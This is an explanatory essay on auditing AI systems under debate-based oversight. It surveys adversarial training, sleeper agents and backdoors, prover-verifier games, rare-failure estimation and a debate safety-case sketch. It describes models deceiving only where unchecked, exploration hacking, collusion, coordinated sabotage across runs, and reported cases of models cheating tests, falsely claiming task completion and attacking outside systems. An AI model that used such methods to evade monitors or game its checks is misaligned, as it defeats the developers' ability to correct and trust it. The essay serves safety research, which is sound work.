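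Examples written to fool the final filter worked nearly as well on the earlier filters, so most of the remaining weaknesses had been there from the start and three rounds of training had not removed them. The remaining failures did seem milder. In the worst example found for the original filter, a character has lost a hand, while the worst one for the final filter implies that someone's father is dead. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had. The 26-minute average applies only to these contractors, and a more skilled attacker might find worse failures in the same time.

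This is also a short time for a system meant never to fail. If each further programme of this kind doubled the time again, it would take about twelve more before one attacker needed a working year to find each failure. Ziegler and colleagues used a filter with only 304 million parameters. They expected a larger one to do substantially better but thought it would face essentially the same problem.

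Much of the filter's reliability on ordinary stories came from its strictness. It blocked any sentence it scored above about 0.2 per cent, which meant rejecting about a quarter of the harmless ones. This hardly affected the quality of the stories because the language model could try again. A policy in a question tree could similarly pass every node where its confidence is low to a person, but this would not catch errors it makes with high confidence, like KataGo's.

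### Failures that the attacker can't trigger

KataGo and the story filter did not deliberately hide their weaknesses. If a policy deceives only where nobody checks, adversarial training could make the deception harder to find. *Sleeper agents* are models with a planted behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears in the input. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that such behaviour can survive standard safety training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise the trigger more accurately, so they looked safe in tests but kept the hidden behaviour.

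If the attacker finds only inputs that resemble the trigger, training can stop the bad behaviour on those inputs but leave it in place on the real trigger. This removes the examples that might have revealed the remaining behaviour. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the result does not show that ordinary training would produce it. But a policy that stops failing the attacker's tests may only have learned to recognise them.

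An attacker may also be unable to produce the trigger. Christiano's example is a policy that misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048. The policy can check this by multiplying two numbers, but nobody can write such an input until someone has factored RSA-2048. In the transit example, the trigger could be a valid digital signature from the city's finance office, which anyone can verify but only the office can create.

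Christiano proposed letting the attacker describe such inputs without producing them. Evan Hubinger developed the idea in 2019 under the name relaxed adversarial training. For example, the attacker might describe "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then judges whether the policy would behave unacceptably on inputs that fit the description, and training penalises the policy if it would. In Hubinger's version, an amplified form of the policy serves as both attacker and overseer.

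For a description α, the penalty is

P(α) · P(failure | α),

where P(α) is the probability that an input fits the description when the policy is in use. If one input in 10,000 fits and the policy would fail on half of those, the penalty is 0.00005. This is the probability of meeting a failure that fits the description, so it can't be higher than the policy's overall failure rate.

Including P(α) also solves a problem with descriptions such as "an input that would make the policy lie". Christiano wanted to rule these out, because a policy could hardly avoid failing on inputs defined by its own failure. With Hubinger's formula, such a description does little harm if the inputs it describes are very unlikely to occur.

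The difficult part is estimating P(failure | α). The overseer can't run the policy on an input that nobody can write, so it has to predict the policy's behaviour from the network's internals. Hubinger concluded that the method depends on better transparency tools, which help people understand what a network is computing. An overseer made of copies of the policy might also share the policy's mistakes.

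Christiano thought such tools could find deception in particular, because training makes a network competent only at things it does during training. To deceive people skilfully on an unchecked node, a policy would therefore need abilities that it also uses on checked ones. An overseer could look for signs of these abilities while the policy answers ordinary training questions, without having to find what triggers the deception.

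He also warned against relying on training to remove whatever failures the tools find, because repeated training might eliminate only the ones that people can understand. If developers are unsure of their methods and the tools reveal a potentially catastrophic failure, he thinks they should treat it as a near miss and seriously rethink the project.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that relaxed adversarial training could help find many kinds of attack more efficiently, as could latent adversarial training, which disturbs the values inside a network instead of changing its input. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, methods for finding contexts in which a model behaves badly might also help extend its argument beyond low-stakes settings.

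### Training a checker against a deceiver

More recent experiments have focused on recognising failures. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems and a much smaller one, the verifier, to judge them. They instructed the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. They rewarded a helpful prover for correct solutions that the verifier rated as convincing, and a sneaky one for wrong solutions that the verifier rated as convincing.

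In each round, the verifier first trained on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions from earlier provers, and the prover then trained against the new verifier. The sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. To check that this was real progress, Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers only to deceive the verifier. After the initial round, none of these attackers beat a verifier with about a hundredth of the prover's computing power within 8,000 training steps. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained exploitable until the fourth round.

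This is more encouraging than the results in Go, where new attackers kept winning. However, Kirchner and colleagues describe their attacks as far from complete, and a longer or different search might have succeeded. They also had the correct answer to every problem, which gave the verifier reliable examples of failure to learn from. Most nodes of a question tree would require training without known answers, which they left to future work.

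A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor training settings as the cause, but they suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. If so, using two copies of one model in a debate has a drawback.

People also judged the solutions, with 45 seconds for each. Over the rounds of training, they became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The decline comes from a pilot study with design flaws, but it fits how the sneaky solutions changed. Early ones had several obvious mistakes, while later ones often had a single subtle one, such as a sentence turned into the wrong equation. Adversarial training thus produces a better deceiver as well as a better checker.

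The reward for being easy to check also made the helpful prover less accurate than a model trained only to be correct, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports avoiding it by dividing the work between two models. A solver tries to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites the solution in a form that the verifier can check. This removes one reason to give up checkable answers, but the verifier still has to detect any errors that a faithful translation carries over from the solution.

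### Checking the critic

A critic can also cheat. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to read mathematical proofs, list their flaws and give each proof a score s′ of 0, ½ or 1. Human experts had scored the same proofs, and the verifier's reward was

1 − |s′ − s|,

where s is the experts' score. The verifier could earn the full reward for a flawed proof by giving it the right low score and inventing the flaws. In a debate, this would be a Bob who wins with a false objection because Alice's answer happens to be wrong.

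Shao and colleagues trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the flaws the verifier reported were real and justified its score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores didn't change. The same meta-verifier supplied part of the reward, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning what gets a high rating instead of from better analysis.

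The verifier then provided the reward for a model that writes proofs. Without special training, this model tended to label its own proofs correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws in them. Shao and colleagues had the model assess its own work and based 24 per cent of the reward on that assessment, so it received a higher reward for admitting a real mistake than for denying it.

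As the proofs became harder, people could no longer label them quickly enough. Shao and colleagues replaced them with an automatic procedure, based on the observation that it is easier to confirm a reported flaw than to find one:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a flaw, also several times, and a majority decides whether the flaw is real.
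3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis finds a real flaw, the proof gets full marks.
5. In all other cases, the proof goes to a human expert or drops out of the training data.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. Experts also marked the final model's best competition proofs, which gives an independent check on the result. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 of the verifier's analyses.

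This is strong evidence that models can learn to find errors in long arguments and that checking the critic is practical. But the verifier could read each proof in full, so the experiment did not test errors in branches that nobody checks.

The procedure also relies on the verifier's mistakes being at least partly random. If each analysis has a 10 per cent chance of finding a flaw, 64 independent analyses will all miss it in only about one in 850 cases. If the verifier never recognises that kind of flaw, all 64 will miss it every time. The meta-verifier can't catch it either, because it only reviews flaws that the verifier has reported. The proof then gets full marks, and the verifier is trained to accept the mistake in the next round.

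Training rewards the model that writes the proofs for finding such blind spots. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research institute FAR.AI, warns that a helper model is more likely to be exploited when it supplies the reward for the main one. Training the main model then also becomes a search for the helper's weaknesses. The paper considers a helper safer if the main model's training goal is largely independent of the helper's output, as with a tool that only inspects the finished network. Developers could use such a checker only for testing, but they would then have to resist training on the failures it finds.

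## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a sample

Adversarial training can find failures, but it doesn't measure how likely the remaining ones are. Random checks that find no failures give only an upper limit on the failure rate. Some newer methods estimate the rate before anyone has seen a failure, using information that auditors lose when they record only whether an answer was right.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a policy may answer the same question correctly 999 times and falsely the next time. An auditor who asks once will probably record a pass. Measuring the probability of a false answer would show that this question is much riskier than one the policy answers falsely once in a billion times.

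### Forecasting from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this probability the query's elicitation probability. Their method, developed mainly at Anthropic, extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a sample:

1. Draw a sample of queries like those the model will receive in use.
2. Measure each query's elicitation probability p, either by sampling many outputs or by calculating the probability of one particular output.
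3. Convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n should exceed, and convert that score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, whose tail gives this line. They support the choice with an analogy to how language models improve with training, and with plots, many but not all of which are roughly straight.

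If the line holds, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose auditors measure 1,000 questions from the transit tree. The highest probability of a false answer is 10⁻³ and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁴. Using only these two points for simplicity, the exponent shrinks from 4 to 3, a factor of ¾, between the riskiest question in 100 and the riskiest in 1,000. Repeating that factor gives the forecasts in the last three rows:

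| Number of questions | Exponent | Probability of a false answer to the riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% |

Asking each of the 1,000 questions once would probably have produced no false answers. But according to the forecast, a million questions will include at least one that the policy answers falsely about one time in 18.

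The forecast is sensitive to a few measurements. If the highest value were 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1, the last figure would be 15 per cent, and if it were 0.05 per cent, the last figure would be 1.4 per cent. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it. Estimating a probability of one in 10,000 by repeated sampling also takes tens of thousands of answers to a single question, and a person or program has to judge each one.

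### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested whether they could predict when models would output information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability that any single query among 10,000 to 90,000 others would elicit the information. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. Newer models have since replaced all four.

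The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. If the 72 per cent and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the rest missed by a factor in the thousands on average. The tail fit underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the bell curve.

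These tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 outputs per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any output that contained a key term. Their extrapolations were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 when they assumed that the highest probability in the sample would stay the highest. This test covered at most 10,000 queries, so it extrapolated less far than the earlier ones.

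Measuring probabilities can therefore make a spot-check more informative, since a sample of 1,000 queries gave rough but useful information on 90,000 queries. But Jones and colleagues always drew the sampled and unsampled queries from the same source, so they did not test what happens when the queries change.

### Failures that leave no trace in the fit

Suppose one question in a million concerns an unusual type of tunnel, and the policy always answers such questions falsely. A sample of 1,000 questions has a 0.1 per cent chance of including one. If the sample contains none, the auditors would still forecast a 5.4 per cent chance of a false answer to the riskiest question in a million, when the true figure is 100 per cent. The fit works only if risk rises gradually from the sampled questions to the worst ones. A policy that deceives only when it recognises that nobody is checking may show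 no such rise on audit questions.

Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent.

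Angell and colleagues then estimated the risk for 30 per cent of 7,725 reworded requests and used the results to predict the worst risk among the other 70 per cent. The predictions were reliable. However, there were 25 versions of each request and the split was random, so the sample probably included close variants of most of the unseen requests, whereas it would include none for a new kind of tunnel question.

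### Importance sampling

Instead of extrapolating, an auditor can sample risky cases more often and correct for having done so. This is called importance sampling. If p(x) is the normal probability of an input x and q(x) is its probability under the new sampling rule, then

P(failure) = the average, over inputs drawn from q, of (p(x)/q(x)) · F(x),

where F(x) is 1 if the policy fails on x and 0 if it doesn't.

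Suppose an auditor of the binary tree has a clue that points towards the single flawed leaf at each split, and follows it 70 per cent of the time. The auditor is then 837 times as likely to reach that leaf as in a random descent, so 10,000 descents should find it about eight times. Counting each find as 1/837 corrects for the higher likelihood and gives the correct estimate of about one in a million.

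If the clue points the wrong way at half the splits, the auditor reaches the leaf only about once in six million descents. Nearly every set of 10,000 descents will then give an estimate of zero. The method is correct on average over many repetitions, but the auditor cannot tell from a single run that the clue was bad. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and notes that it can make estimates unstable or cause them to collapse, even when the new sampling rule produces more failures overall.

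In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center tested importance sampling on language models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. They counted it as a "failure" when the model gave a particular token the highest probability of coming next. The inputs were random strings of tokens, such as English words or fragments of code, drawn from eight distributions.

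For each case, they ran the model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs to find the true probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 2¹⁶ (65,536) times, so plain sampling would almost always have missed the chosen token.

One version of importance sampling calculates how much each possible input token raises the target's score, draws the helpful tokens more often, and repeats with the new inputs. It treats each position separately. A second version takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs with high scores, so it can also find combinations of tokens that raise the score together.

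### Estimating from a model's activations

Importance sampling still requires finding failures. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a scrambled 256-bit number. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a chosen number, but treating the outputs as random gives a sensible estimate of the probability that a random input produces it, one in 2²⁵⁶.

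They looked for a similar shortcut using activations, the numbers a network computes on its way to an output. For each of 65,536 ordinary inputs, their method records the activations just before the output and splits them into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations. The estimate is the share of these sets that would produce the target token, so it can be positive even if none of the original inputs produced that token.

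The table shows the average loss for each method, where p is the true probability, q is the estimate, and the loss is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess, standing in for plain sampling | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

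A perfect estimate has a loss of zero. A method that always estimated about 11 times too high, or four times too low, would have a loss of 1.48. All three methods beat plain sampling, but their estimates were still rough. Recombining activations helped less as the models grew, and using far more samples didn't close the gap, because the two parts of the activations are uncorrelated but not independent.

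These losses also make the methods look more accurate than they are. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that before computing the losses, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while recombining activations tended to give estimates that were too high.

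Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into more common ones. It starts with many sets of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If one in ten passes each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million. This was often more accurate than the older method of recombining activations, but the older method did better when the scoring heavily penalised underestimates. The new method may find activations that no real input could produce. Parulekar and Liu say their estimates are not safety guarantees, and they tested only the same small models.

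Importance sampling has also worked on larger models, for the different problem of estimating how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed request. Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of the model by shifting its activations, sampled answers from that version, and weighted them by how likely the original model was to give them. This matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Many requests had a small chance of getting a harmful answer. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when sampled once per request, and to 74 per cent when sampled 10,000 times per request.

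All these methods need a test that detects the failure. In Wu and Hilton's experiment, the test only had to identify a token. Angell and colleagues used other models as judges, and they warn that a capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that a judge misses. If a judge always accepts the false claim that a cost estimate "already allows for inflation", every method here will estimate the rate of that error as zero.

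### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when triggered, like that of the sleeper agents. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a malicious trainer can use digital signatures to add a backdoor to any model. Only the holder of a secret key can trigger it, and people without the key cannot efficiently tell the altered model from the original by querying it.

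This first result leaves open whether someone could find the backdoor by inspecting the network. A second result shows that, for certain training algorithms that use random features, no efficient test can find the backdoor, even with access to the weights and training data. The attacker uses the required algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers. Both results rely on standard cryptographic assumptions and on someone planting the backdoor deliberately, so they don't show that ordinary training would create one.

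An accurate estimate of the failure rate would not help much when a model fails only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Ordinary inputs almost never contain one, so the true failure rate is practically zero until someone uses the key. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating failures over a distribution broad enough to give every input that could occur in deployment at least a tiny probability. The estimate would then have to be precise enough to distinguish a tiny probability from zero, and failure would have to be defined so strictly that the model could never fail by accident.

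The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) also studies when defence is possible. It assumes that the attacker's strategy must work for a randomly chosen trigger, so the attacker can't choose one that is especially easy to hide. With unlimited computing power, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it. With limited computing power, defence is strictly easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes rich enough to support obfuscation. Obfuscation here means scrambling a program so that it still works but nobody can efficiently understand it, which is different from an obfuscated argument in a debate.

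Large neural networks can represent very complicated functions, so no defence is likely to work for every possible network. A defence might still work for the networks that ordinary training produces.

### From single questions to paths

None of these experiments used a question tree, where an error may depend on a whole series of splits and answers. Auditors would need to sample paths instead of separate questions, and measure the probability that each path contains an error. That probability would be higher than the risk at any single node, because small risks add up along the path.

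The paths would also have to resemble those that matter in use, so auditors would need to repeat the estimate whenever further training changed how Alice splits questions. Paths from the same tree share nodes near the top, so 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 independent queries. A tail fit that ignored this could greatly understate the uncertainty.

Importance sampling multiplies together the corrections for each step along the path. Angell and colleagues give such a formula for conversations with several turns but leave testing it to future work. In the binary tree, suppose the auditor picks one particular side of each split with probability 0.7, and the flaws are unrelated to that choice. The auditor then needs about 33 times as many descents as plain sampling to get an equally precise estimate. If the probability is 0.9, the auditor needs about 750 million times as many.

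A more cautious approach would decide during the descent which paths to sample more. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) does this for text, using a model's internal activations to judge which partly written answers seem likely to end in a failure and shifting more of the sampling to those. Liu, Didier and colleagues report better efficiency and reliability than plain sampling on safety-related tasks.

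In a question tree, this would require a signal at each node that shows whether a path is getting closer to an error. In an obfuscated argument, the debaters have no such signal, so an auditor relying on the debaters' knowledge would do no better than choosing paths at random. Activations would help only if they contained information about the flaw that the debaters couldn't use.

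## The safety-case argument: tolerating rare errors and training during use

Random checks, adversarial training and statistical estimates all miss some failures. One response is to accept that the policy will sometimes be wrong and use it only where a few wrong answers can do little damage. Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving of AISI developed this response in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*.

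The sketch lays out the steps of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use, and identifies where evidence is missing. Buhl and her co-authors don't think anyone could make a strong case of this kind with current techniques.

### A research agent in an isolated datacentre

In their example, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman model for AI research questions that would take a person 5 to 15 days. One copy of the model advises the developers and can't run code. Another copy works as an agent in a datacentre with no outside connection. The developers send the agent a question, let it use the computers there freely for perhaps 12 hours, and receive something like a research paper. They then reset the datacentre.

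The agent might sabotage the research, send out malicious code or escape. Buhl and colleagues analyze only sabotage, in which the agent fakes data or puts false claims in its paper.

The developers train the agent through prover-estimator debate and continue the training while the agent is in use. Each answer or action is debated, and the developers retrain the model on the results at regular intervals. As a stricter check on the final paper, a version of the model trained for this purpose debates it several times, and the developers use the paper only if it survives every debate.

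The safety case rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could gain much by changing its policy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε, during use.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

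None of these claims requires the policy to be right in every branch.

### Why rare errors can be affordable

The fourth claim uses an idea from Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so only the average over a long period matters. This requires, among other things, that no AI system can corrupt its training or seize control before retraining corrects it.

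Suppose a system makes T decisions. Let D be the most that one decision can cost, and let k be the delay before retraining, measured in decisions. Christiano's goal is for the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as its developers intend, to grow no faster than

D · k · √T.

This is called a regret bound. If T becomes four times as large, the bound only doubles, so the average loss per decision halves.

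To derive the bound, Christiano scores each possible decision by how well things would turn out if the system behaved as intended from then on. The total loss is the sum, over all decisions, of the gap between the intended decision's score and the actual decision's score, so training on these scores reduces it directly. If the training loss is convex, which ensures that any local minimum is also a global minimum, a standard result for gradient descent gives the √T in the bound.

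The bound isn't proven for neural networks, because their losses aren't convex. Christiano expects something similar to hold if training can find a well-behaved model about as easily as a badly behaved one. He also starts by assuming a perfect training objective.

Suppose the city council uses a policy for a million small cost checks, each worth £20 in saved labour. A wrong answer costs at most £100, and retraining takes effect after ten decisions. Leaving out the constant factor, the bound is

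£100 × 10 × √1,000,000 = £1 million,

or £1 per check. The checks are worth £20 million in total, so the council can afford the errors.

Suppose one of the million questions is whether a tunnel lining will hold, and a wrong answer could cost £1 billion. The bound rises to £10 trillion, which is too high to be useful. A policy that gets only this question wrong has an error rate of one in a million, but that error costs 50 times what all the checks are worth.

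D has to cover every decision, including those in branches nobody has examined. Before relying on the bound, the council would need to know that no such question is hidden among the routine ones. This depends on how people use the answers, and the council can partly enforce it by refusing to act on an answer above a certain value without further checks.

In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues add a second term for errors that remain at equilibrium:

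D · k · √T + D · ε′ · T.

If ε′ is 0.1 per cent, the second term is £100,000 after a million checks. Both terms reach £10 million after 100 million checks, and the second is larger after that. However long training continues, the bound on the average loss never falls below 10 pence per check. The first term covers mistakes that retraining corrects, while the second includes mistakes that the judge accepts, such as the false statement that an estimate "already allows for inflation". The council can tolerate these accepted mistakes as long as D is small.

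Averages are of little use when a mistake can't be repaired. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most regret guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable. They instead multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so a 99.9 per cent chance per round gives only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. They prove that, in general, a learning algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for help or face near-certain catastrophe.

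Low stakes for each decision don't guarantee safety either. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still do great harm there if people didn't understand the steps.

### Strategies that training never tries

Training can't reward what a model never tries, so a model could deliberately avoid certain actions to keep training from reinforcing them. This is called exploration hacking.

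Suppose Bob can see the flaws in Alice's tunnelling estimates but never disputes them. He loses debates he could have won, and training can't reinforce the better move because he never makes it. Alice's estimates keep earning reward, and the debates never enter the bad branch. Both policies stop changing, so they may appear to have reached an equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues consider this the main threat to their first claim, though they describe that judgement as mostly a hunch.

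Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that models deliberately trained to resist reinforcement learning could do so in some settings, but that simple forms of this behaviour were detectable.

The sketch therefore requires exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't giving up much reward by leaving strategies untried. Buhl, commenting as Marie_DB, explained that this would also be evidence against collusion, because a debater who keeps quiet about a flaw gives up the extra reward it could earn by pointing it out.

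Buhl and colleagues don't know how to obtain robust guarantees, but they list several ideas:

- **Predicting the gains.** Train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- **Sampling many answers.** Take the best of many attempts by a trusted model, and use the result to estimate how much improvement more training should be able to find.
- **Explaining the network.** Use its internal workings to judge whether training stopped at an equilibrium or because the model failed to explore.
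- **Perturbing the weights.** Look for signs that some additional training data would have an unusually large effect on reward.
- **Studying deliberately flawed models.** Build models that hack exploration and test which training methods overcome it.
- **Training Bob further.** Keep Alice fixed and train Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't hiding a weakness.

The last idea is the easiest to picture, but it works only if Bob explores properly himself. If both are copies of one model, they may avoid the same branch.

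*Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) suggests another approach, which is to search for inputs that are close to the training questions but would make a seemingly well-behaved model behave badly. Such a search could reveal a particular bad branch, which an estimate of average reward could not. Pfau thought an efficient search would need access to the model's internals.

Average reward is a poor measure of performance on rare branches. If tunnelling comes up in one debate in 10,000, Bob loses at most 0.01 per cent of the available reward by never disputing it. The developers would therefore learn almost nothing about how he handles tunnelling from evidence that he loses less than 1 per cent.

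A commenter on the version that UK AISI posted online argued that a universal solution to exploration hacking would be nearly as hard as the whole alignment problem. For example, a model might know a password that people can check but can't guess. If the password is 12 random lower-case letters, there are about 95 million billion possibilities, so training would almost never come across the right one and reward it. A full guarantee would therefore require a way to get the model to reveal whatever it knows.

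The same commenter thought that ordinary exploration problems could also be fatal, since the debaters must perform well across an exponentially large structure that nobody can explore. More training would probably keep improving the debaters, so developers might never see a clear point at which they had trained enough. These are strong objections to a worst-case guarantee. The commenter was more hopeful about handling particular cases at limited capability levels, which is closer to what the datacentre example needs.

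### Whether equilibrium answers are true

To support the second claim, Buhl and colleagues imagine expanding the entire question tree, with every argument and counterargument and a simulated human judge on every path. Nobody could run this computation, but they argue that debate at equilibrium would give nearly the same answers, and that most of those answers would be true even after small disturbances.

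The full tree could still be misleading. Suppose Alice includes land purchases in "construction cost" in one branch and leaves them out in another. Each leaf may be true under its own definition even though the answer at the top is false. Neither a judge who sees one leaf at a time nor an auditor who checks every leaf separately can notice the inconsistency. Cross-examination addresses this problem, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. Buhl and colleagues hope that a future protocol will combine the two.

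Some true answers may also lack a step-by-step argument, as Barnes and Christiano pointed out, and the protocol may then give no useful answer.

Because there are so many debates, a model has to simulate the human judge, so the developers would have to limit the systematic errors of both people and the model that imitates them. Random errors should average out during training. But the simulated judge might deliberately misrepresent what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Buhl suggested in a comment that the judge could be a much less capable model, which might be incapable of exploration hacking.

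As with the tunnelling questions, a small average error can hide a high error rate on one kind of task. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29 per cent of samples. These figures don't measure what debate training would achieve. But if impossible tasks made up one task in 1,000, a 45 per cent error rate on them would add less than 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate.

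### New questions during use

The sketch addresses the problem of unvisited branches most directly through continued training. The developers don't have to predict every kind of question, because they train on the questions that come up. If people begin asking about an unfamiliar type of tunnel, the policy may answer badly for a while, but debates should expose the errors and retraining should remove them.

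Training during use also makes it harder for a policy to behave well in training and badly in use, since every answer in use becomes a training example. For this to work, the developers have to retrain often enough and update all copies of the model. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Buhl, Pfau and Irving, also see continued training as a promising way to handle changes between training and use.

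However, each debate still follows one path through the tree, so most of the sub-questions behind each answer remain unchecked, even though the top-level questions now come from real use. Retraining also can't remove a mistake that Bob can't see or that the judge accepts.

New questions may also be unfamiliar to the judges. In the comments on UK AISI's post, one reader worried that debaters could lead human or simulated judges into subjects where their judgement fails, especially in philosophy, either gradually or through an argument that works like a jailbreak (an input designed to get around a model's safeguards). Buhl replied that the plan was to keep the questions asked during use similar to those in training and to continue training the simulated judges too. The reader pointed out that the problem could already arise during training, when a debater asks something the judge has never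 considered.

A further reply compared human judgement to Newtonian physics, which fails at very high speeds but was reliable over a wide range before anyone knew what would replace it. People may be able to tell that a question lies outside the range where they have tested their ideas, even if they can't answer it. The system could then decline to answer, which would be safer but would give up some of the model's abilities. A developer who accepted this limit might fall behind competitors who didn't.

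### Errors that add up

Low stakes don't protect against an agent that can coordinate its errors. Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent acts as a highly competent adversary wherever the judge can't catch an error. They then ask how many bad actions the agent would need to sabotage a piece of research, and how likely it is to get that many in one run.

Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, sabotage takes five bad ones, and the agent errs on 0.1 per cent of actions. The average run contains one bad action. If the errors are independent, only about 0.4 per cent of runs contain five or more. But if the agent takes five bad actions in every fifth run and none in the others, its error rate is the same and sabotage succeeds in 20 per cent of runs. To keep the chance of sabotage below 0.1 per cent however the errors are grouped, the developers would need an error rate below one in 200,000.

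Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop the agent from continuing a plan in the next run. But Buhl and colleagues note that separate runs might coordinate without exchanging messages, because they use the same underlying model. Two copies that reason alike may choose matching parts of a plan.

A model can do harm without making an error at any individual step. Pfau described a model that gives reasonable answers to every query while steering researchers away from a promising direction or preparing a codebase for later backdoors. A spot-check would correctly rate each answer as good. He suggested designing a game in which the model's choices among equally good answers would pass a limited set of tests for randomness, so that the model couldn't use those choices to pursue a hidden goal. Nobody has yet shown how to design such a game.

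In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed cases. This is encouraging for those models and tasks, but it doesn't rule out sabotage that appears only in rare situations or that reviewers can't recognise.

The argument also depends on the datacentre staying isolated. In 2026, OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and a July disclosure from Anthropic described agents under test breaking into outside organisations' systems, so developers need evidence that an environment is isolated. In September, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

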